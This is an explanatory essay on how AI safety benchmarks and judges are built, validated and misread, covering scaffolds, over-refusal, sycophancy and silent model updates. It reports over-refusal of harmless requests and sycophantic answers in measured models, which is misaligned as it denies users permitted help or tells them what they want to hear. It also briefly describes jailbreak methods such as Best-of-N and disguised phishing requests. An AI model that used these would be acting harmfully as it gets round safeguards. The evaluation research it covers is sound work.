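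The human labellers, however, saw only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This saved money, because most attacks end in refusals, but it filled the sample with doubtful cases and left out the easy ones. A judge's accuracy over a complete test run would probably be considerably better than a coin flip.

False alarms distort results most for attacks that make many attempts. The Best-of-N attack may try 10,000 variants of one request and keep the answer that a judge considers worst, which may be a real failure of the model or a harmless answer that the judge wrongly marked "unsafe". *A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of its "unsafe" marks that humans confirm. If the reported rate is 80% and humans confirm half of the marks, the corrected rate is 40%.

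Judge models can also grade well. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers in English, Chinese and a mixture of the two, and a person graded 185 of them without seeing the model's grades. Their agreement on which answers gave harmful help reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A simple program that searched for fixed phrases labelled under 1% of answers unsafe and missed most of the cases that the judge model found. Replacing judge models because of their errors would mean relying on a program like this or paying human graders.

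In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six LLM judges grade answers by GPT-4o-mini. The judges were fairly consistent on violence and crime but not on advice in regulated fields such as finance. There, Claude Haiku 4.5, unlike the other five, marked most answers unsafe on the ground that a language model should not give such advice. Checking the answers for accuracy cannot settle that disagreement, because it is about what the policy should be.

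The same study shows how agreement figures can mislead. On the advice questions, the judge Command-A gave the same safety verdict across six languages in 98.7% of cases. It gave almost every answer the same verdict, so agreement would be high whether or not the verdicts were right. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09. A developer that reports "98% agreement" for its judge should therefore also report how many of the answers were unsafe.

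Judges also don't all err in the same direction. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, three judges missed violations more often than they raised false alarms. For one of them, Fanar, the ratio reached about 20 to one, but it fell to about five to one when the instructions included examples. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compares automatic judges on 35,508 answers to Chinese safety questions and finds none that is best on every measure. A developer therefore can't apply a standard correction and has to check its judge against human graders separately for each category of harm.

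### Whether two tests of the same harm agree

Separate results for each category matter because a developer may make a narrow claim, for instance that its model resists requests for help with fraud. If two benchmarks both measure this resistance, their fraud prompts should rank models in roughly the same order. Psychologists call such agreement convergent validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of mathematics benchmarks, whose scores should move together if they all measure mathematical reasoning. Psychologists also look for discriminant validity, which means that scores on a test of one thing should not correlate too strongly with scores on tests of other things.

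Khan and Hadfield-Menell applied a method that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published in 1959. They ranked the models by their unsafe rate on one benchmark's fraud prompts, ranked them again on another's, and compared the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical orders give 1, and unrelated orders give about 0. The convergent correlation is the average over all pairs of benchmarks. The discriminant correlation for fraud compares the fraud ranking with the rankings on every other category in the same benchmark. A category passes if its convergent correlation is higher than its discriminant correlation. For fraud, this means that the fraud rankings from different benchmarks match each other more closely than they match the rankings for other harms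 within the same benchmark.

| Harm category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 |
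| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 |

With 13 models, a correlation of 0.842 means that a model typically shifts about two places between the two rankings, and a correlation of 0.290 means that it shifts four or five. Fraud passes by only 0.029 and the next three categories by less than 0.01, so a pass is weak evidence in such a small sample. The large drop between the first seven rows and the last three is stronger evidence. A model that scores well on one benchmark's privacy prompts may score poorly on another's.

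This is probably because fraud is concrete. Designers working independently would probably agree that a finished phishing email is unsafe. When Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts on which scorers disagreed most, they found many that fall between discussion and assistance. Some ask how data breaches expose private information. Others ask how a person might react if someone collected their travel history without consent, or for ways "I could" use phone calls to learn personal details. Scorers differ on whether an explanation counts as help, and on whether to consider the user's stated intention or only the content of the reply.

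The comparison matched categories by their names, so the privacy sections of two benchmarks may cover different things. That weakens the result as a criticism of any one benchmark. But a reader who sees only a "privacy" score in a published table also has only the name to judge by.

### What "safer than" can mean

Many safety claims compare models, and a comparison can still hold under a harsh scorer if the scorer is equally harsh to every model. Khan and Hadfield-Menell therefore checked whether the order of the models stayed the same across combinations, leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it barely distinguished between models. They ranked the models from 1 (least safe) to 13 (safest). Google's Gemma 2 always ranked between 11 and 13. Of the three abliterated models, whose refusals had been deliberately removed, two always ranked between 1 and 4. A claim that Gemma 2 refuses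 more harmful requests than those two models would hold on any of these tests.

The middle of the table was much less stable. Depending on the prompts and scorer, one finance model moved across nine rank positions, and another finance model and a medical model each moved across six. A company could probably find a benchmark showing that its finance assistant is safer than a rival's, and the rival might find one showing the opposite. Such a claim should rest on results from several scorers, or the company should at least disclose which scorers it tried before choosing one.

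Leading models may also score too close together for small differences to be informative, a problem called saturation. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to commercial models. The models that Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested were small, and nine of the 13 were abliterated or adapted by third parties. Changing the scorer had the largest effect on those groups and a smaller effect on the ordinary general-purpose models. If a commercial model refuses nearly every blunt request, scorers have few responses to disagree about, and an unsafe rate close to zero cannot vary by 15 points.

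Rankings of leading commercial models could be even less stable than rankings of the 13 models, because leading models resemble one another much more. The 13 included some that refuse almost nothing, and such extremes raise correlations because they stand out on every test. Leading commercial models also tend to write the long, qualified answers on which scorers disagree.

In a larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 56 benchmarks, 39 of them on safety, on 53 models, including ten closed commercial ones, among them versions of Claude, GPT and Grok. They dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings looked unreliable and grouped the rest by what each was supposed to measure. Model rankings agreed consistently across tests of the same ability, such as reasoning, but often did not across tests with the same safety label. For refusal, bias and the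 detection of unsafe content, the correlations frequently fell to zero or below.

Sharing a scoring method predicted agreement between benchmarks better than sharing a concept label did. In a regression on all pairs of benchmarks, the coefficient for sharing a type of scoring (judge model or other) was 0.526, while the coefficient for sharing a concept was −0.058. Desai and colleagues regraded four benchmarks with a second judge and got nearly the same result, so the quirks of one judge do not explain it. They also split the models at October 2024 and found that scoring method outperformed concept by more among the newer models. The problem is therefore not confined to small or old models, although this study too used models without the filters of a finished product.

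The results support some of the safety labels. Tests of refusal and tests of over-refusal, which count how often a model turns down harmless requests, gave opposing rankings with an average correlation of −0.42, which suggests that they measure different things. Designers created over-refusal tests because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on refusal tests. Desai and colleagues also warn that a weak correlation doesn't always indicate bad design, since a concept such as bias may have several parts that need not correlate.

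### Audits of whole collections

These experiments cover a few dozen tests. To learn how common the weaknesses are, Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were of contested concepts. About 53% gave evidence of construct validity. When comparing results, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, which readers need to tell whether a two-point lead is more than chance.

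Most of these benchmarks test abilities, and only about 8% concern alignment. 81% use exact matching for at least some of their scoring, and 17% use judge models. Grading is therefore easier in the general field than in safety, but the general field's record is still mixed. The percentages are approximate because two experts reading the same paper agreed only moderately (kappa of about 0.52).

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and compared them with practice in safety engineering, where risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. They found that 81% of the benchmarks test only for known risks that the designers defined in advance. The main or only result reported by 79% is the share of answers that pass or fail. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those justify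 their scale with research, industry standards or usage policies. Yu and colleagues coded the papers by hand and present their counts as indications of a trend.

A pass rate also leaves out how often people make the request. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real queries in that category. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. Combined with estimates of how common each kind of request is in a public collection of chats, these rates give roughly 1 unrefused request per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hate. The test failure rate for hate is about twice that for self-harm, but the estimated exposure is about six times as high. The result depends on how accurate the estimate of real use is, and the method counts every answer that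 isn't a refusal as a failure.

One worked example adds severity by estimating the annual cost of copyright claims against a platform with 3.6 million queries a year. GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of the copyright tests in the HarmBench benchmark. The example assumes that about 1% of queries would resemble such attacks, that about 0.2% of infringements would lead to a legal claim, and that each claim would cost about $31,600. Multiplying these numbers gives a cost on the order of $10,000 a year. This is an illustration, and much higher damages or a much larger platform would raise the result a hundredfold or more. The benchmark supplied only the failure rate, so a company would have to get the other four numbers elsewhere.

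### Safety scores that follow ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) first argued that many safety scores simply rise with a model's general abilities. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting such gains as progress on safety.

They began with the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, such as school mathematics and medical questions. After rescaling the results so that each test had the same average and spread, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of tests on which the models differ most. This mix accounted for about 71% of the variation, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others. Each model's value on this mix became its capabilities score. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between these scores and the results on each safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher result always meant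 safer.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, settled questions | Naming the right person when the text gives the answer | 0.77 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round refusals | −0.31 |
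| BBQ, open questions | Not guessing from stereotypes | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

For comparison, the ability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined are closely tied to ability. But more capable models did slightly worse on the jailbreak tests and much worse on sycophancy. The researchers also found that people could seldom tell from a benchmark's description which group it would fall into.

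The Brier score is a good illustration of how ability can slip into a safety measure. Researchers use it to check calibration, meaning whether a model that says it is 70% sure is right 70% of the time. A lower score is better, and the score has two parts:

Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Only the first of the Brier score's two terms measures calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its score is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 95% of the time and reports 85% confidence is less well calibrated, yet gets a better score of 0.01 + 0.0475, or about 0.06. In the data of Ren and colleagues, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy on a general knowledge test, against 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone. The Brier score works for comparing two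 calibration methods on one model, but it is misleading for comparing the calibration of different models.

Ren and colleagues compared each benchmark with one overall measure of ability. Desai and colleagues also compared the benchmarks with each other, which can show whether a test resembles others with the same label more than it resembles tests of something else. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests. When a BBQ passage doesn't give the answer, a model that names someone may be following a stereotype, or it may have failed to detect that the answer is missing. The figure from Desai and colleagues averages these questions with ones the passage does answer, so it is less precise on this point than the 2024 results, which are separate for each type.

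In the BBQ results in Anthropic's September card, Mythos 5.1's clearest lead over the other models was on the settled questions, where scores correlate with ability. BBQ's designers included those questions for comparison with the open ones, and Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for presenting better results on them as a gain in safety. Anthropic also publishes the bias scores, which makes its results easier to interpret than a single accuracy figure.

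Greater ability can itself make a model safer. A health chatbot that knows more about drug interactions will give fewer dangerous answers, and the patient benefits whether the improvement came from a safety team or a larger training run. Ren and colleagues accept much of this. They write that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, and that a safety property correlated with ability will probably improve as models do. They conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that greater ability won't solve.

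They deny that overall risk must therefore fall, since knowledge that helps prevent a poisoning can also help cause one. The WMDP results support them, because the most capable models also knew the most about dangerous biology. Correlations are also limited as evidence. The 26 models ranged from very small to fairly large, and a correlation that is strong across that range may be weaker among a few leading models of similar ability. Companies that train larger models may also spend more on safety, which would make capability and safety scores rise together even if neither caused the other.

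The dispute matters most for claims about what a developer has achieved. Users benefit if a new model gives fewer false answers than the old one, whatever the cause. To show that its safety work caused the improvement, the developer could test the same model with and without that work, or use a measure that doesn't rise with ability. Ren and colleagues prefer the second option because they expect that once a score becomes popular, developers will abandon any norm of holding the model constant and raise the score by building a more capable model.

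## Testing a bare model and shipping a product

Most of the scores discussed so far came from bare models, but customers get the model together with everything the company has built around it. A developer that quotes a bare-model score for its product therefore assumes that those additions don't make the score much worse.

### What each layer does to an answer

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website, and a customer asks which painkiller to take for a sore back. He takes a blood thinner, which makes some common painkillers risky, but he doesn't mention it. The bare model receives only his question. In the product, the question passes through several layers, each of which can make the answer safer or more dangerous.

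The pharmacy's system prompt might require the chatbot to ask about other medicines before it recommends anything. It might also include an instruction to promote the chain's own ibuprofen. Developers also use system prompts to make late fixes, as Anthropic did with its instructions on self-harm. Another company that builds on the same model writes its own system prompt and may leave out the fix.

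Filters on questions and replies can make up for a weakness in the model, as OpenAI's did for the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested. They can also block too much. If the pharmacy's filter treats every mention of an overdose as a sign of self-harm, a parent whose child has swallowed tablets may get the number of a crisis line when she needs poison control.

Memory could supply the missing fact if the customer mentioned his blood thinner in a conversation last spring, but it could also bring up a prescription he has since stopped taking. A tool that searches a current database of drug interactions can correct what the model learned in training, while one that reads web pages can give it a wrong dose or expose it to a prompt injection. If the chatbot can also place orders, a mistake may lead it to have the wrong product shipped.

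A scaffold is software that runs a model in several steps, or runs several cooperating copies of it. One copy might draft the answer and a second check it for drug interactions. Another design splits the question into parts, has a separate copy answer each part and then combines the results. In that design, even if the customer did mention his blood thinner, the copy that looks up back pain remedies might never receive that detail.

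### The same questions through three scaffolds

In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), David Gringras of Harvard University measured how much scaffolds change safety scores. He gave six models the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. He registered his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, which limited his freedom to choose the analysis with the most striking result.

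The questions came from four sources. BBQ tests for stereotypes, as before. TruthfulQA asks the model to pick the true answer from a list that includes common misconceptions. In a sycophancy set that Anthropic published, a user describes himself and asks for an opinion, to test whether the model picks the answer he would like to hear. The last set combines XSTest and OR-Bench, which mix harmless requests that sound harmful with some that are harmful. A "safe" result there means refusing the harmful requests and answering the others.

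In the direct condition, the model received each question in a single call. The scaffolds worked as follows.

- ReAct: the model alternates between reasoning, using a tool and reading the result, for up to five rounds. It had a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt, but no access to the web.
- Critic: a second copy of the model reviews the first copy's answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false statements, and the first copy may revise its answer once.
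- Map-reduce: the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate calls answer them, and a final call combines the answers.

Gringras put 2,617 questions to six models under four conditions and collected 62,808 answers. He excluded 2,696 answers, 2,000 of them because they had come from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro, which left 60,112.

Across all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct answers were safe, compared with 75.1% under ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% under map-reduce. The first two scaffolds thus lowered the score by about 0.8 percentage points each. Gringras had set 2 points in advance as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision about release, and both effects fall within that margin. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.4 to 8.1. Borrowing a measure from medicine, he expresses this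 as the number needed to harm:

1 / 0.073 ≈ 14

On this mix of questions, map-reduce produced about one extra failure for every 14 answers. The table shows each model's safe rate in the direct condition and the percentage-point change under each scaffold.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
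| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (without sycophancy) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

Averaging the four benchmarks also combines four different meanings of "safe". Map-reduce cut the share of true answers on TruthfulQA from 83.5% to 64.2%, but it raised the score on XSTest and OR-Bench by 8.4 points. The critic had a small average effect, but it also moved scores in opposite directions. On BBQ, it raised accuracy on the open questions from 96.8% to 98.6% and lowered it on the settled ones from 84.9% to 67.9%.

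A follow-up experiment suggests that the wording of the review instructions causes much of this effect. Gringras ran chains of four calls that differed only in how insistently they told the model to look for bias or for misconceptions. With the mildest wording, BBQ accuracy changed by less than 4 points in each of the six models. The most aggressive warnings about bias lowered it in all six, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2, mostly because models began to answer "unknown" when the passage contained the answer. Aggressive warnings about misconceptions raised TruthfulQA scores in all six. A company could therefore change its product's scores by editing one sentence of the review instructions, without changing the model.

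### How map-reduce lost the answer options

The large loss under map-reduce has a partly mechanical cause. The call that splits the question receives all of it, including the answer options, but the calls that answer the sub-questions, known as workers, receive only their own piece. The final call receives the original question and the workers' answers.

In the BBQ item about two book-club organisers, for instance, the model can choose the 78-year-old, the 22-year-old or "unknown". A worker might receive only the open-ended question "Which organiser was forgetful?", with no reminder that "unknown" is acceptable. If the worker names someone, the input to the final call will include a confident wrong answer.

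Gringras recorded 723 of the internal calls to check which ones included the options. He found option markers in 75 of the 150 inputs to the splitting step and 75 of the 150 to the final call, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers. (Some of the questions had no options.) He then changed the scaffold so that every worker received the options, with a note to consider them, and reran 100 TruthfulQA and 100 BBQ questions on five models.

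| Model | Safe answers out of 200, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Missing options therefore explain most of Opus 4.6's loss and apparently none of Llama 4's. Longer reasoning probably doesn't explain the rest. When Gringras just asked models to reason at length before answering, their scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered their scores on the same questions by 5.5 to 30 points.

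Few customers attach a list of options to their questions, so this exact fault would be rare in a chatbot. But a split that drops "I take a blood thinner" could do similar damage. Gringras didn't test that kind of loss, and his benchmarks could not have detected it.

### Multiple choice against open questions

Answer options can raise or lower scores even when nobody splits the question. Gringras gave five models the same 220 questions with and without options. The models resisted sycophancy in 53.3% of answers without options, compared with 33.7% when they had to choose from a list. Removing the options also raised scores by 4.8 points on BBQ and 5.7 on TruthfulQA, but lowered them by 9.2 on MMLU, a general knowledge test that he included for comparison.

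The question format also changed which model looked best. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic of the five on multiple-choice questions, scoring 57.1% against 42.1% for Opus 4.6. On open questions, Opus 4.6 led with 75.0%, against 60.0% for GPT-5.2.

Part of the gap may come from the grading, because a program read the chosen letter in the multiple-choice form and a judge model graded the open-ended answers. Gringras treats the difference as an effect of the whole procedure and doesn't claim that a model becomes less biased when the options are removed. The format gap alone doesn't explain the map-reduce result either. Models scored higher on BBQ and TruthfulQA with open questions, but lower with map-reduce. In the format comparison, each model saw the whole passage and could hedge, but the workers in map-reduce saw fragments, and the final call still had to pick an option.

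### Opposite effects on two models

Map-reduce changed the average score on the sycophancy questions by only 0.4 points, but it had large and opposite effects on two of the models. The share of non-sycophantic answers fell from 49.0% to 32.2% for Opus 4.6 and rose from 11.0% to 29.8% for Llama 4. The two models were 38 points apart when Gringras called them directly and 2.4 points apart inside the scaffold. A company that had chosen Opus 4.6 over Llama 4 because it was less sycophantic would have lost nearly all of that advantage by running it this way.

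Gringras's tentative explanation is that when a model splits a question, it may copy the user's politics, values or opinions into the sub-questions. Final answers were sycophantic 74.6% of the time when the model had done this and 60.3% when it hadn't. Opus 4.6 copied such details in half of the items, and Llama 4 in about a quarter. Gringras found this pattern after the fact by searching for keywords, so it may not be the cause.

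These results are a good argument for testing each configuration, since neither a model's direct score nor a scaffold's average effect predicted how the model would score with that scaffold. Gringras also estimated how reliably an average over his four benchmarks would separate safer models from less safe ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, he got 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88, so the average could be very unreliable or very reliable. For that reason, the scorecard he proposes for developers has no overall score.

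The experiment does not show that scaffolds are generally harmful. Two of the three had almost no average effect, and the third was a simple design with a fault that its builder could largely fix for some models. In a small test on 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek V3.2, Gringras's map-reduce scaffold lowered the score by 28 points, while a LangChain version, whose workers also receive the original question, lowered it by 4. He cites work by Rosser and Foerster, whose automated search for multi-agent arrangements that improve safety achieved a gain of 79.4%. The same scaffold can also both help and harm. Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2 refused 37.1% of harmless requests, down from 57.1%, but Llama 4 refused 83.2% of harmful ones, down from 94.4%.

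### Grading errors and the use of Opus

Gringras is unusually open about how easily his own conclusions could have been wrong. An earlier version of the paper used keyword matching to decide whether a model had refused. This method agreed poorly with the judge model that later replaced it (kappa of 0.35), and relying on it would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. With the judge model, an apparent 14.2-point decline for DeepSeek V3.2 became a 3.6-point rise. In a side test of commercial frameworks, a search pattern meant to find the answer letter matched the pronoun "I", which inflated a 15-point gap to 48 points. Gringras found the bug by reading the raw answers.

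The main results are more reliable because a program graded 81% of the answers by comparing the chosen letter with an answer key. Gemini 3 Flash judged the rest. When Opus 4.6 regraded a sample, the two models agreed on about 95% of the records that could be compared.

Opus 4.6 also creates a conflict of interest, because Gringras used it as the main tool for building the test software and then tested it. All models ran through the same code, but small choices about how to lay out prompts or read answers may favour the model that helped make them. When Opus 4.6 is excluded, the map-reduce loss shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points and remains highly significant, but the small effects of the other two scaffolds lose statistical significance. Gringras asks for an independent team to replicate the study using software built with a different model. Quirks in the sycophancy questions may also favour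 or penalise Opus 4.6, because an earlier Claude model wrote the questions.

His scaffolds were also simpler than most products, with no web search, memory or ability to act. Gringras cites other researchers who found unsafe behaviour in 51% to 73% of risky scenarios when they gave agents realistic tools. That figure comes without a bare-model comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the unsafe behaviour was due to the tools.

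### Whether a model can be safe by itself

The experiment assumes that a bare model has a safety score, which a scaffold then raises or lowers. Some researchers reject this assumption. Traditional safety engineers assess a system under the conditions in which people will use it, which for a self-driving car means particular road layouts, speed limits and weather. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this downstream safety. They contrast it with upstream work on frontier models, which examines whether a model can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, whatever the application.

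The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the sharpest case against upstream testing in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI Snake Oil in 2024. Their argument about misuse has four premises.

1. Many harmful tasks look just like harmless ones. A phishing email asks the reader to open a link before a deadline, as countless ordinary work emails do, and the malicious part is the page behind the link.
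2. The model often doesn't see the part that makes the task harmful, because an attacker has no need to reveal it.
3. A model that cannot tell the two uses apart can prevent the harmful one only by refusing both. To rule out phishing, it would have to stop writing emails.
4. Refusing both costs too much, since most people who want help with an email are doing nothing wrong.

They conclude that defences against misuse have to lie mainly outside the model, for example in email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, and that it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying a context. The same reasoning applies to disinformation, because a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context himself.

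Blunt benchmark prompts don't show whether a model will help with a disguised harmful request. A model that refuses to "write a phishing email" may write the same email for someone who calls it a reminder to staff.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim in ways that people who quote the title often forget. They write mainly about misuse, and consider the argument weaker for bias, toxicity and accidents. They make an exception for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They also see some use in red-teaming and in training models to refuse.

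The second premise looks weaker now than it did in 2024, when the typical case was a model writing one email. An agent that researches the target, builds the fake login page and sends the message has most of the incriminating context. The conclusion is less affected, because the agent gets that context through its tools and memory. A test of single replies from the bare model would still miss both the danger and the agent's chance to recognise it.

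### The case for removing the safeguards

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, accepts several of its points but objects to its blanket claim. It argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that choosing between them takes judgement.

The case for testing a model without the rest of the product is clearest for dangerous capabilities. A developer that wants to know whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon has good reason to switch off the filters first, because filters can fail and anyone who steals the model's weights can run it without them. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without safeguards, so the bare model is close to what some users have.

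But a strictly bare model may be the wrong thing to test here too, because tools and scaffolds can make it more capable. Gringras notes that Anthropic, and later OpenAI and Google DeepMind, adopted scaffolds for their tests of dangerous capabilities, though not for the tests of bias, sycophancy and truthfulness in their model cards. To find out the worst a model can do, a tester should remove whatever restrains it and add whatever makes it more capable. If the model still can't do a dangerous task, the shipped product probably can't either. If it can, the developer has to test the safeguards on the product as customers receive it.

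### Matching the claim to the evidence

In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose that every claim should state the level its evidence comes from, a rule that could settle part of this dispute. They distinguish four levels. The claims in the last column are examples of these levels for the invented developer and the pharmacy.

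| Level | What the evidence covers | A claim it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The weights and the training | "We trained the model to refuse such requests" |
| Response | Answers to fixed inputs | "The model refused 98% of these 300 prompts" |
| Interaction | Conduct over several turns with a user | "The chatbot asks about other medicines first" |
| Deployment | The system in its workflow, with its policies and oversight | "Customers rarely receive dangerous advice" |

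Their reasoning rests on a simple formula:

B = f(M, S, C)

B is the behaviour of the deployed system, and M is the model's weights. S is everything built around the model, including prompts, memory, tools and the user interface. C is the context, meaning the users, the task and the oversight. In their example, two clinics use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. The first passes on the model's immediate reply. The second has software that makes the model ask for the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. Any score that depends on M alone will be the same for both clinics, although the second is plainly more careful.

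The logic is sound, but it mainly shows that a bare-model score can't make us certain how a product will behave. The score could still be a good forecast if most choices of S changed behaviour only slightly. Gringras's averages suggest that it often is for ReAct and the critic. It would have been a terrible forecast for DeepSeek V3.2 on TruthfulQA, where map-reduce lowered the score by 37.8 points. The effect of S should therefore be measured for each product.

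Vishwarupe and colleagues made one such measurement by running three models under four sets of instructions. Two coders who did not know which instructions applied rated the 180 transcripts. Instructions to help users check the model's answers raised Claude Opus 4.7's rating for such help from 0.42 to 2.00 on a scale from 0 to 2, while GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 under all four sets. The sample is small, with 15 transcripts for each combination of model and instructions, and the rating measures help with checking answers rather than harm. Still, the result agrees with Gringras's finding that the same addition can greatly change one model and have no effect on another.

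They also audited 16 benchmarks, most of which test general quality or ability, and found none that scores whether an answer helps the user verify it. They concede that their criteria come from research on human-computer interaction and are not neutral.

The strongest practical objection is that only tests of bare models are cheap, repeatable and comparable between companies. Every product is different, and nobody can test them all. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that comparison matters, and suggest giving every model the same fixed scaffold. That would make results comparable, but the test scaffold would still differ from the one customers use. Another objection is that companies already monitor their products in use. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that clicks, retention and completed tasks show whether a product serves the company, but may be weak evidence of whether users can trust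 it.

### The cross-tests of August 2025

The system examined in a careful safety test can be far from the product the public uses. In the summer of 2025, the rivals OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through a public API, the interface that software developers use, and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models so that the tests could run. OpenAI described this as common practice for tests of dangerous capabilities.

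Some results depended on the set-up. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more mistakes. OpenAI had restricted tools such as web browsing, so a chatbot that can look things up might decline less often and make fewer mistakes. In another test, OpenAI replayed conversations in which its red-teamers had manipulated particular models. The Claude models did well, but these attacks had not been tailored to their weaknesses.

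According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, most of Anthropic's tests used text-based scaffolds that did not follow OpenAI's recommendations for its API, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage.

OpenAI warned that its results did not directly represent real-world misbehaviour or allow exact comparisons. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* nevertheless presented the exercise as useful to businesses choosing a model. These businesses would buy a service with the safeguards switched back on, and would add their own system prompt and tools. They might also buy a different model, because OpenAI had launched GPT-5 in early August, before the results came out.

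## Whether the version tested is the version served

A business may choose a model for its safety record and find itself using a different one a few weeks later, without having changed its own software. The model runs on computers owned by its developer or a hosting company, and the customer's software sends requests to a model name. Whoever runs the model decides which version handles requests sent to that name. The invented developer's third assumption, that it serves the version it tested, can therefore become false soon after launch.

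### What can change after the test

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts these changes by where they occur. A developer can train the model further, replace it with a smaller one that imitates it, or store its weights at lower numerical precision (quantization), which makes it cheaper to run. The developer can also leave the weights unchanged and edit the system prompt, retrain a filter, connect a new tool, or reduce the computing power the model may use for each answer. The chatbot and the API may also run different versions, and routing software may switch models mid-conversation.

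Abraham and Bucknall call a change a silent update if it materially affects what users experience and the company doesn't disclose it. Loosening a filter without telling anyone would count, even though the weights stay the same. Retraining the model would not count if the company announced the new version and its date.

Customers who want a model that stays the same can ask for a snapshot, if the company offers one. Many instead use an alias, a name that the company can point to a new version at any time. According to Google's documentation, the alias of a Gemini model always points to the latest stable version. Customers who use an alias get improvements and safety fixes automatically, but a test result for an alias applies only to the version it pointed to on the day of the test.

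### The name "deepseek-chat"

The Chinese developer DeepSeek used one alias, "deepseek-chat", for more than two years. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists the versions behind it.

| Date of change | Version behind "deepseek-chat" |
|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 |
| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 |
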